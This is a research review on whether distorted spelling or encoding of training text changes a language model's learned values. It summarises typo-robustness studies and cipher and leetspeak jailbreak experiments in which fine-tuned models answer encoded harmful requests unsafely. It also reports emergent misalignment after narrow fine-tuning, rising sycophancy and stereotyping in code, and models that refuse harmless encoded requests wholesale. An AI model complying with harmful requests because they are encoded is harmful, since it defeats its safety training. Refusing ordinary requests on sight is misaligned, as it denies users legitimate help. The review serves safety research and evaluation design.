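# Whether misspelled, stylised or encoded training text changes the values a language model learns

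## The question and how it can be tested

Large language models learn from text, and text varies in how it is written as well as in what it says. Spelling, capitals, script, dialect and style together make up its surface form. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, has mostly dealt with what training text says. Here is one piece of advice in four surface forms:

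- Plain: Tell the truth, even when a lie would be easier.
- With typos: Tell teh trtuh, even wehn a lie woudl be easeir.
- In capitals: TELL THE TRUTH, EVEN WHEN A LIE WOULD BE EASIER.
- In leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits that resemble them: T3ll th3 truth, 3v3n wh3n 4 l13 w0uld b3 34513r.

Someone who reads English gets the same advice from every line. Suppose a developer trains four copies of one model on thousands of sentences about honesty, each copy in a different one of these forms, and then asks all four in ordinary English whether to own up to a mistake at work. They might all answer alike. The leetspeak copy might instead have learned to value honesty only in leetspeak conversations, or it might mainly have learned to write like someone who uses leetspeak. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with spelling as the only difference, so most of the evidence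 comes from related experiments.

### Kinds of variation

Researchers have not settled on terms for altered spelling. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found that researchers use "noise", "typo" and "misspelling" for much the same things, and sort them into anywhere from three to fourteen categories. Sociolinguists tend to avoid "misspelling" because it implies the writer is at fault, and use "spelling variation" instead. "Orthographic distortion" is a useful narrower term for a change to the spelling or characters of a text that leaves its meaning recoverable.

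Random typos are the simplest case. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) attributes them to slips and fast typing, and introduces a program that imitates them using each language's keyboard layout. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), the researchers used that program to insert, delete, substitute and transpose characters at three strengths. They applied it both to standard English prompts and to the same prompts rewritten in the style of a second-language writer, to measure the two kinds of variation separately and together. They warn that heavy editing can destroy information the task depends on. If a model learns nothing from heavily edited text, the reason may be that too little of the content survived.

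People also respell words on purpose, for emphasis ("the truuuth"), to mark membership of a group, or to slip past a content filter. An encoding applies one rule to the whole text. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, set three conditions for the encodings they tested: the rule must be reversible, the result must look unlike any ordinary way of writing, and decoding must not require solving a puzzle. Leetspeak falls between respelling and encoding. It follows rough rules, but people write it, so a model's training data may well include examples from the web.

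| Variation | Example | Does the choice of words change? | Does the tone change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random typos | "teh trtuh" | No | A little; the writer may seem careless |
| Deliberate respelling | "the truuuth" | No | Often |
| Capitals | "THE TRUTH" | No | Yes, towards emphasis or shouting |
| Encoding | A fixed rule replaces every letter | No | Not once decoded |
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic or in Latin letters | No | Usually little |
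| Dialect | "Don't be telling no lies" | Often, and the grammar too | Often |
| Style | "Speak true, though falsehood tempt thee" | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter who changes only the spelling of a training set also changes what its author seems to be like. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, asked people and language models to rate pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of a single word, such as "never" and "nvr". They rated how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer seemed and how old the writer might be. The models' ratings generally correlated strongly with the human ones, although the spread of the ratings differed.

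### How a model learns from text

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Much of the text comes from the web, and developers first filter it to remove duplicates and reduce harmful content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

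Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example usually pairs a request with a good answer, and the model still learns by predicting the next token. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, used roughly 13,000 such examples, while later systems often use millions.

Preference training teaches a model which answers people prefer. Annotators compare answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then use its scores to train the main model further. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons.

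In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A user puts examples in the prompt, such as a few plain sentences beside their encoded versions, and the model continues the pattern only while those examples remain there.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and found that most of the change in the models' values came from supervised fine-tuning, often very early. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak after about 9% of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a neutral stance hardly changed (0.01), but that of a supportive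 stance rose by 0.15. Standard preference training then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets mostly expressed the same values. The study did not examine pretraining, so an earlier influence remains possible. Still, supervised fine-tuning looks like a sensible stage at which to vary the spelling, and most of the relevant experiments change the training text there.

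### What counts as a value

Researchers use a model's "values" to mean stable tendencies in its answers, without implying anything about inner experience. To measure values on open questions, Bhatia and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 550 prompts on 11 topics. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the set of these three probabilities, each averaged over all the answers on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

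Li and colleagues measured three other tendencies: refusal, sycophancy (flattery) and stereotyping. They scored refusal by the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, sycophancy by how often a model adopted the position a user favoured over the reference answer, and stereotyping by how often it chose a stereotyped answer when the facts given did not settle the question. Each score is an alignment failure rate, the share of test prompts on which a model acts against the values its training was meant to instil. These rates can differ widely within one model. Tested in plain English, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the harmful requests and stereotyped answers to 2.0% of the ambiguous questions, but sided with the user 52.0% of the time. Researchers who report that values survived a change of spelling therefore need to specify which values they tested.

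A low rate of unsafe answers can also mean that the model could not read the requests. Before any special training, Meta's Llama3-8B gave no unsafe answers to encoded harmful requests, but it also scored zero on every set of encoded exam questions that Li and colleagues tried. Researchers can detect this comprehension failure by reporting the model's score on an ordinary task, in the same spelling, next to the rate of unsafe answers. A model that has lost some of its ability may also give bad answers that look like the result of bad values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore counts a change as misalignment only if it reflects changed behaviour and not lost capability.

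Scoring can also go wrong, because most of these experiments use a language model as the judge, and a judge may react to the form of an answer. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that, after a Llama model was fine-tuned on factual answers rewritten with swearing, the automatic judge marked down replies that were crude but harmless. Switching judges and telling the new one that profanity was acceptable reduced the bias without removing it. A model that answers in leetspeak could lose marks in the same way, which is one more reason to write the final test in plain text and get plain-text answers.

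### Two forms of training, two forms of test

Crossing the form of the training text with the form of the test gives four cases.

| | Test in plain text | Test in distorted text |
|---|---|---|
| Training in plain text | The ordinary case, and the baseline | Most of the published evidence, including work on ciphers and leetspeak |
| Training in distorted text | The question of whether distorted training text changes a model's values | Whether a model keeps to its values in a form it has learned to read |

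The design is older than ChatGPT. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2018 experiment by Heigold and colleagues, who trained translation and grammar-tagging systems on clean text, on text with scrambled words, and on text with a tenth of the characters swapped or replaced, then tested every system on every version. Performance fell noticeably whenever the test contained a kind of distortion that the training had not. That experiment measured ability. Most researchers studying values have stayed in the top right of the table because they were interested in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answthat a model was trained to refuse. If a model learned to refuse in plain English but fails to refuse in a cipher, that shows something about how far its values extend, but very little about what it would have learned from training on the cipher.

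Li and colleagues come closest to filling the bottom row. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on encoded text with no harmful examples, after which it gave unsafe answers to 40.3% of encoded harmful requests and 1.7% of plain ones. Learning the code had barely changed its behaviour in plain English. But the training text was ordinary task material with no particular values to teach, so the 1.7% shows only that training on encoded text need not damage values a model already has. In further runs they mixed in encoded harmful examples. When these made up a fifth of the data, the unsafe rate reached 79.7% on encoded requests and 5.3% on plain ones, so the harmful examples may have slightly affected the model's behaviour in plain English too. Without a matching run on the same harmful examples in plain spelling, it is impossible to tell how much the encoding limited that effect.

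Another related study does keep the lesson fixed. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) took 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice, and made further versions by putting only the assistant's replies into German, capitals, Shakespearean English and verse. The version in capitals is very close to the experiment needed here, because it changes no words. But the researchers wanted to know whether a model could keep the style and drop the bad advice, and their main misalignment rates are averages over all the versions, including the unmodified one.

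Larger changes of form can matter. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Recasting the examples, for instance from medical advice into computer code that returned the same advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents did not reliably produce the effect, while question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Neither result transfers directly to spelling, because a request for code sets a different task from a request for advice, and a question-and-answer pair already resembles the test.

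Small side effects of a change can mislead researchers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment, but an apparently rapid recovery from it largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the responses. Respelling also affects length, because it tends to break a text into more tokens, so a leetspeak training set is usually longer in tokens than the same text in plain English. A clean experiment would train two copies of one model on the same value-laden sentences, with a different spelling for each copy and some control for length, and then give both copies the same plain-English test.

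### Three possible answers

The values a model learns might depend on what its training text means rather than how it is written. If a model maps all four versions of the sentence about honesty onto much the same internal representation, then whatever it learns should attach to that representation. The four copies of the model would then answer the question about the mistake at work in the same way.

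Values might instead stay tied to the form of text in which the model learned them. The leetspeak copy would then become more honest in leetspeak but behave much as before in plain English. A developer who tested only one kind of text could see excellent results without learning how the model behaves on the other.

On the remaining view, spelling is evidence about who is writing, and a model predicts text better if it can infer that. Training on misspelled sentences about honesty might teach the model honesty along with whatever it associates with careless writers. Those associations could then affect its output in plain English, even though nothing in the content expressed them. This is the only one of the three views on which respelling a training set that contains nothing about values could still change the model's values.

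All three could hold for different kinds of variation. A model might learn the same values from text with scattered typos as from clean text, apply what it learned from a cipher only when using that cipher, and treat a stigmatised respelling as a sign of the writer's character. A single result would not always show which one holds. If the copy trained on leetspeak were no more honest in plain English than before, it might have learned to be honest only in leetspeak, or it might not have been able to read its training text.

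## How much meaning a model recovers from distorted spelling

A model that cannot understand leetspeak sentences about honesty cannot learn honesty from them. Whether it understands them depends partly on how misspelled words are processed before they reach the model.

### From letters to tokens

A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of common character sequences, in which frequent words usually have their own entry. It replaces each token with an ID number, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for that ID, so the model never receives the letters themselves. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which can be the single token 66917 or the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable", numbered 602, 8145 and 179086. The text looks the same either way, but the model receives one vector in the first case and three different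 ones in the second.

Typos cause splits of this kind. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "honesty" but none for "honetsy". It has to build the misspelling from shorter pieces, perhaps "hon", "ets" and "y" (the exact split varies by tokenizer), and none of these has much to do with honesty. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which typos lengthened a maths problem from 48 tokens to 63. The model correctly answered 14 to the original problem, but answered 4 to the misspelled version, a number it had copied from the problem.

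Models can often put the pieces of a word back together. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how this happens with words such as "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might cut into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". In the model's first layers, attention, which passes information between tokens, carries it from the earlier pieces to the last one. Later steps retrieve a representation of the whole word, as if from an internal dictionary. When the researchers copied that representation into another prompt, the model treated it as the original word.

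Meaning is harder to recover from a word with a typo, because its pieces do not form the right word. Models learn some spelling indirectly, which helps. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) found a surprising amount of information about letters in the vectors of several models, even though tokenisation discards the letters.

Context also helps a model recover a misspelled word. In "Tell the trtuh, even when a lie would be easier", few words other than "truth" would fit. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for English words that become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". These made up only about 0.12% of the vocabulary of the British National Corpus. The researchers then hid such words in 2.5 million sentences and had BERT, an older language model, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6%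 of the time. When they ignored the order of all the letters, many more words became confusable, but BERT still chose correctly 97.0% of the time. It did worse on some pairs, recognising "spectre" only 39% of the time because "sceptre" fits many of the same sentences. The rest of each sentence was in clean English, though, so a model reading a fully scrambled text would have less context to use.

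Context helps a model least when the damaged word could have been almost anything. In the maths problems that Zhu and colleagues tested, swapping two characters turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time if the swap affected a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. A mistyped number is still a number, and the surrounding text doesn't show what the original was. In text about values, one wrong letter can turn "do not lie" into "do now lie". A model could probably recover the intended meaning from the rest of a long passage, but it might not if it saw only a single short sentence.

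### How much ability typos cost

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* is the broadest test of typos, covering 12 languages and 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its typing-error program, MulTypo, corrupted 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in each test item but left numbers and the task instructions unchanged. At 10%, the models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Reading comprehension scores fell more, with the Qwen models dropping from just over 50 points to about 45. The same models' mathematics scores fell from around 40 to around 27 when 70% of the words were corrupted.

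Half of the 18 were base models, which have had only pretraining, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions scored higher on clean text but often lost at least as many points to typos as the base versions. The tuned Gemma models' scores in mathematics dropped from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning relies too heavily on clean prompts. In some families, larger models lost less. When 10% of the words had typos, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. At the same rate, the Gemma models lost nothing in English, but 10.6% of their score in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian.

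Newer and larger models handle distorted spelling better. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as reported in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, which also used MulTypo.

| Model | No typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
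| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |

Rewriting the problems in the style of a second-language writer lowered accuracy more than any of these typo rates did. With no typos added, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to between 71.7% and 87.4%, depending on which first language the rewriting imitated. On these problems, combining the rewriting with typos lowered accuracy, on average, by close to the sum of the separate losses.

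Part of that loss comes from the altered prompts, which did not always keep their meaning. People who compared a sample of them with the originals judged that both the meaning and the key information had survived in 88.3% of prompts at the 10% typo rate and 63.3% at the 70% rate. For the second-language rewrites, the range was 60.0% to 73.3%, so some of those problems may have become impossible to solve. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, found the opposite ranking, in which spelling errors hurt performance and learner-style phrasing mostly did not. They altered only the instruction to translate and left the sentence to be translated intact, so no essential information could be lost. Even with badly misspelled instructions, the models still translated well, but they followed the instructions less reliably, for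 example adding unwanted text or answering in the wrong language.

Zhu and colleagues report larger losses for a frontier model. With one wrong key in 10% of the words, GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. The tasks differ from those in the table, but part of the gap is probably because these typos could change numbers, which MulTypo leaves unchanged. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that typos in the letters that make up a Korean syllable still lower the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and of the large Qwen3-235B.

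Extra length does not explain the damage. Fillers such as "um" also lengthen a prompt, but Qwen3.5-9B still scored 84.0% on GSM8K with them, against 84.5% on clean text and 56.9% when 10% of the words had two letters swapped. Splitting words into more pieces is not harmful in itself either. When Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of scanning software, words broke into more pieces than with swapped letters, but Llama-3.3-70B lost only 4 points on GSM8K, compared with 16 for the swaps. They attribute the difference to swaps producing pieces the model has rarely encountered, while scanning errors produce familiar ones. Changes of case may be milder still. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), putting everything in lower case had no measurable effect on the 28 models that did the task reasonably well, while typos did the most harm of the four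 changes tested, which did not include all-capitals text.

Reading text as an image, as the model PIXEL does, would avoid some of these problems because there is no tokenizer for a typo to disrupt. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on clean text for two classification tasks, then tested them with typos in 40% of the words. BERT's input grew by nearly 30%, and it lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on one task and 23.7% on the other. PIXEL's input stayed almost the same length, and it lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so tokenisation may not account for the whole difference. However, PIXEL was less accurate on clean English, and it failed to learn the task at all at some settings where BERT learned it every time.

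### What training on distorted text does

Zhu and colleagues tried three remedies for misspelled text: a spellchecker, a warning about typos in the prompt, and having the model rewrite the question itself. None helped consistently. In one reading task, the rewriting cut accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model altered the passage it was supposed to read. In the MulTypo study, adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores, but the gap between clean and misspelled text stayed about the same.

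A model may recover more meaning from distorted spelling if it is trained on it. Sperduti and Moreo trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. One saw the normal text, one saw text with all the letters of each longer word sorted alphabetically, and one saw text with only the letters between the first and last sorted. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the normal model averaged 0.712, the fully sorted one 0.694 and the one with fixed outer letters 0.675. With four times as much training, the model with fixed outer letters reached 0.709, close to the normal model's score. The fully sorted one did not improve, which suggests that sorting every letter had permanently removed some information. Both models trained on sorted text also did much worse than the normal model at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, though even the normal model scored poorly on that test.

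So a model can learn a good deal of English from text that looks badly garbled, but this was a favourable case. Sorting the letters always changes a word in the same way, so "should" becomes "shloud" every time, and the researchers built a new tokenizer for each version of the text. The tokenizer for text with fixed outer letters had "shloud" as a single token, so for that model it was the normal spelling of the word. Random typos give a word many different spellings, and a developer who fine-tunes an existing model normally keeps the old tokenizer, which would split most of those spellings into several tokens.

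Ordinary pretraining probably gives models some practice with typos, at least those that survive the filtering of web text. The MulTypo researchers suggest that this is why models cope better with realistic typing errors than with random ones. When they corrupted 70% of the words in maths problems, a Gemma model scored 38.8 with realistic typos and 12.0 with random ones. Real errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history fit this explanation less well, because they lowered the score to 16.4, but the result is inconclusive because that collection also includes words replaced by others with a different meaning. Fine-tuning can also make models more robust to typos, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports for GPT-2, a small early model. For regular codes, fine-tuning may be what makes the text readable at all, as it was for the Llama model that Li and colleagues taught to read encoded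 text.

These experiments measured language ability, not values. They do suggest that a model's comprehension of distorted text can change as it trains on that text, so testing comprehension beforehand could underestimate what the model eventually learns.

### When a failure to read looks like safety

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) counted comprehension failures separately from safe answers. Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests and used fixed rules to rewrite each in six other forms, making 2,100 prompts. Five small open models answered all of them: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Each of the 10,500 answers counted as harmful (it gave practical help), safe (the model understood the request but gave no practical help), a comprehension failure, or unclear.

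| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Emojis added | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Leetspeak with emojis | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
| Leetspeak, look-alike letters and emojis | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% |
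| Base64, a standard computer encoding | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

The first column shows far fewer harmful answers in leetspeak, mostly because the models failed to understand the requests. Every leetspeak prompt has a plain-text version, so the answers can be compared in pairs. Of the 343 requests that drew a harmful answer in plain text, 242 led to comprehension failures in leetspeak, 67 drew safe answers, 26 drew harmful answers again and 8 had unclear results. The models also misread at least 301 leetspeak requests that they had handled safely in plain text. Only 10 requests drew a harmful answer in leetspeak but not in plain text.

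Some of the failures were obvious. Mistral 7B wrote that it had decoded a Base64 request, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. In another case, it misread a leetspeak phrase as the dimensions of an image.

The averages hide large differences between models. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 91% of the plain requests and produced 85% of all the harmful answers in the study. It misunderstood 84% of the leetspeak prompts. Gemma 2 9B misunderstood only 3% of them, and its rate of harmful answers still fell from 12.00% to 2.33%. Gemma's improvement was therefore mostly real rather than a result of misunderstanding, but the spelling may not have caused it. The leetspeak prompts also contained emojis, and when Maddula kept the normal spelling and added only emojis and a question frame, Gemma's rate fell even further, to 0.33%.

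The labels are also less certain for distorted text. A fixed rule labelled short refusals, and an automated judge labelled the other responses. A human annotator agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels, but with only 15 of 25 chosen from the hardest cases, which were safe answers and comprehension failures on leetspeak and encoded prompts. When they disagreed, the judge usually saw a comprehension failure where the annotator saw a safe answer, so the reported rates of comprehension failure may be too high. They may also be too low, because a bare "I can't help with that" counted as safe even though it does not show that the model understood the request. All five models were small, and Maddula ran at least four of them in a compressed form that may have made reading harder. The study also included no harmless requests, so it does not show whether a model that refused a distorted prompt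 was reacting to the harm in it or to its appearance.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of similar size on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text. When the requests were written in look-alike letters, inside a prompt that labelled the text as encoded, it refused 99% of both. Under the same conditions, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would have given the two models nearly the same score.

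All four models could decode at least 88% of the text with look-alike letters, so Llama's blanket refusals were not caused by an inability to read it. Most of the effect came from the announcement. When Zhang and colleagues kept the announcement but left the request in normal spelling, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests. With a different set of Unicode characters, Mistral-7B could not decode anything, and it refused every request, harmful or harmless. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a model recognises harm, refuses anything unusual, or cannot read the text.

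The problem extends beyond refusals. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), models repeated Bangla slurs 95.5% of the time when the slurs were in Latin letters and 68.7% of the time when extra spaces broke them up. The researchers attribute the drop to broken tokenisation and found no sign that the models had become more careful.

### How far this applies to larger models

Comprehension failure is probably much rarer in the largest models, although the evidence from safety tests is thin. GPT-OSS 20B, which Maddula reported separately because part of its run used different settings, misunderstood 4% of the leetspeak prompts and answered 94% of them safely. Tests across languages also suggest that larger models understand more. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked whether answers that contained nothing harmful were genuine refusals.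 Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 40% of the sampled Chinese and Hindi answers were genuine refusals. Among larger open models and closed commercial ones, the share was between 70% and 91% in every language, and at most 11.7% were failures to produce a usable answer. Reading an unfamiliar language is a different problem from reading distorted English, so these figures are only a rough guide.

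The same leetspeak training set could affect a frontier model and a small model in opposite ways, because only the frontier model can read it from the start. Most experiments on training use small models, so a finding that they learn nothing from distorted text might not hold for a model that can read it.

Researchers can test whether a model understands a request by scoring it on an ordinary task in the same spelling or by asking it what the request says. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used the second method for prompts that mix languages, asking Gemini in a separate step. Gemini recovered both the request and the operation in 70.4% of cases. The researchers point out a problem with restricting the analysis to prompts the model understood, which is that these prompts may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026)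 uses a test that does not rely on the model's written answer to determine what it can recover.

In the experiment with four copies of a model, a researcher could ask the leetspeak copy to restate some of its training sentences in plain English at several points during training. If it could do so from the beginning and still behaved no more honestly in plain English, poor reading would not explain the result. If it learned to read the sentences only near the end, it would have had far less useful training than the plain-English copy, and a fair comparison would have to allow for that.

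## Whether values taught in plain text apply in another spelling

A model that can read an unusual spelling may still behave differently in it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed mismatched generalisation as an explanation. Pretraining covers such varied web text that a model picks up many abilities nobody set out to teach it, such as reading common computer encodings. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and probably very few in strange formats. As a result, a model can know how to answer a harmful request in one of those formats without having learned to refuse it.

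They distinguished mismatched generalisation from cases in which a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Those cases can arise in ordinary English, and the safety training applies to them but doesn't always make the model refuse, whereas under mismatched generalisation it doesn't apply.

The researchers found that GPT-4 could follow instructions in a standard encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, and that it refused harmful requests less reliably there than in plain English. They concluded that building larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because safety training has to cover each new kind of text a model learns to read. Their evidence was indirect, though, because they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude and checked each prompt format with only one harmless request, which gives little idea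 of how well a model works in that format.

### Measuring ability and safety together

Li and colleagues report each model's score on ordinary tasks and its alignment failure rate, both in plain text and in code. The plain and coded tests use the same kinds of task, drawn from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The harmful requests come from AdvBench. Each test set has 100 items. Two language models rated each decoded answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as unsafe only if both gave it at least 3.

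The task scores help rule out the possibility that a model fails because it can't understand encoded text. If it scores about as well on exams in encoded text as in plain text, but its failure rate rises sharply, it can understand the requests but isn't applying the restraint it shows in plain English. Exam scores and failure rates are on different scales, so Li and colleagues compare how much each one changes between plain and encoded text.

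Most of the experiments used a code that replaces each letter according to a fixed rule, and the models had to learn the code during the experiment.

### Llama3-8B learns a code

Llama3-8B could not read the code until Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 33 million tokens of maths problems, exam questions and general requests, with the requests encoded. One version of the training set contained nothing harmful. In the others, 5% to 20% of the examples were encoded harmful requests with harmful answers.

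| Training | School maths, plain | School maths, code | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless only | 67.0% | 64.3% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| 5% harmful | 64.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| 10% harmful | 63.3% | 64.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| 15% harmful | 66.3% | 58.7% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
| 20% harmful | 65.7% | 60.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |

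After the harmless training, the model did about as well in code as in plain English. It scored 41.7% in code and 42.3% in plain English on MMLU, and 72.7% and 69.7% on ARC-Challenge. But its refusals did not carry over to code. Li and colleagues call this pattern alignment–utility asymmetry, where "utility" means the ability to do useful tasks.

Refusals had probably become rarer than the 40.3% figure suggests. When the researchers sorted the encoded answers from one run, 41% complied with the harmful request, 49% were unclear and 10% were refusals. None failed because the encoding was garbled.

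Unlike exam questions, harmful requests usually ask for open-ended advice or a piece of writing, which might be easier for a model in code. To check, Li and colleagues rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones with the same subject area, structure and approximate length. They tested Llama, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 mini, all fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples. When the requests were in code, success on the harmless versions fell by 0.7 to 4.4 points, while unsafe answers to the harmful originals rose by 51 to 64 points.

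The answer format could also have created the gap. In the main experiment, the model wrote out each encoded exam question in plain English before answering it, but answered harmful requests directly in code. The researchers repeated the harmless-only training using the same format for exam questions and harmful requests. Llama's failure rate in code was 41.3% without the plain-English step, almost the same as before, and 14.3% with it. Gemma's rate was 48.7% without the step and 20.7% with it, close to its rate in plain English. Writing the request in plain English first seems to restore much of the caution a model shows with ordinary spelling.

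### Other models and other values

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service, which applies safety checks. They taught Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet the code with about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt.

| Model | Learned the code from | Harmful examples | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 10% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
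| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt | 10% | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt | None | 1% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompt | 10% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompt | None | 0% | 28% |

Most of Gemini's 43.0% depends on harmful examples in the prompt, and a model whose prompt shows it complying with harmful requests may well continue the pattern. The 11% without them is a better estimate of the code's effect alone. Claude, by contrast, gave more unsafe answers when all the examples were harmless. Perhaps the harmful examples made it more cautious, but the researchers did not test that.

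Gemini could clearly read the code. With only harmless examples, it scored 83% on encoded MMLU questions and 89% on plain ones, and its other two scores barely changed. Claude's MMLU score dropped from 90% to 59%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the model not answering directly.

The gap also appeared in the two values tested besides refusal. Gemini sided with the user on 52.0% of questions in plain English and 68.7% of encoded ones, while GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 56.0% to 70.3%. On questions where the facts did not settle the answer, Gemini's rate of stereotyped choices rose from 2.0% to 15.7% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 7.3% to 28.7%.

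These results are weaker evidence than the ones on refusal. Both models had seen encoded harmful examples, and there is no version that saw only harmless ones for comparison. The models could also have given some of the stereotyped answers because they misread the questions. Each of those questions has three options, so a model that guessed would pick the stereotyped one about a third of the time. Li and colleagues report only how often the models chose the stereotyped option. If the models chose against the stereotype just as often, they were probably guessing.

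### When the code is damaged

If the model gives unsafe answers because it understands the encoded requests, enough damage to the code should lower the rate of unsafe answers. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B with 10% harmful examples, randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the encoded text. Each cell below gives the score on encoded school maths, followed by the rate of unsafe answers in code.

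| Strength of damage | Deleted characters | Replaced characters | Inserted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0% / 64.3% | 60.3% / 64.0% | 60.3% / 65.7% |
| 20% | 18.7% / 18.0% | 18.3% / 29.7% | 10.0% / 60.7% |
| 40% | 1.3% / 0.7% | 2.7% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 36.0% |

Deletions and replacements worked as expected. At the highest level, the model could no longer do the maths and gave almost no unsafe answers. Its failure rate in plain English stayed at or below 4.3% throughout.

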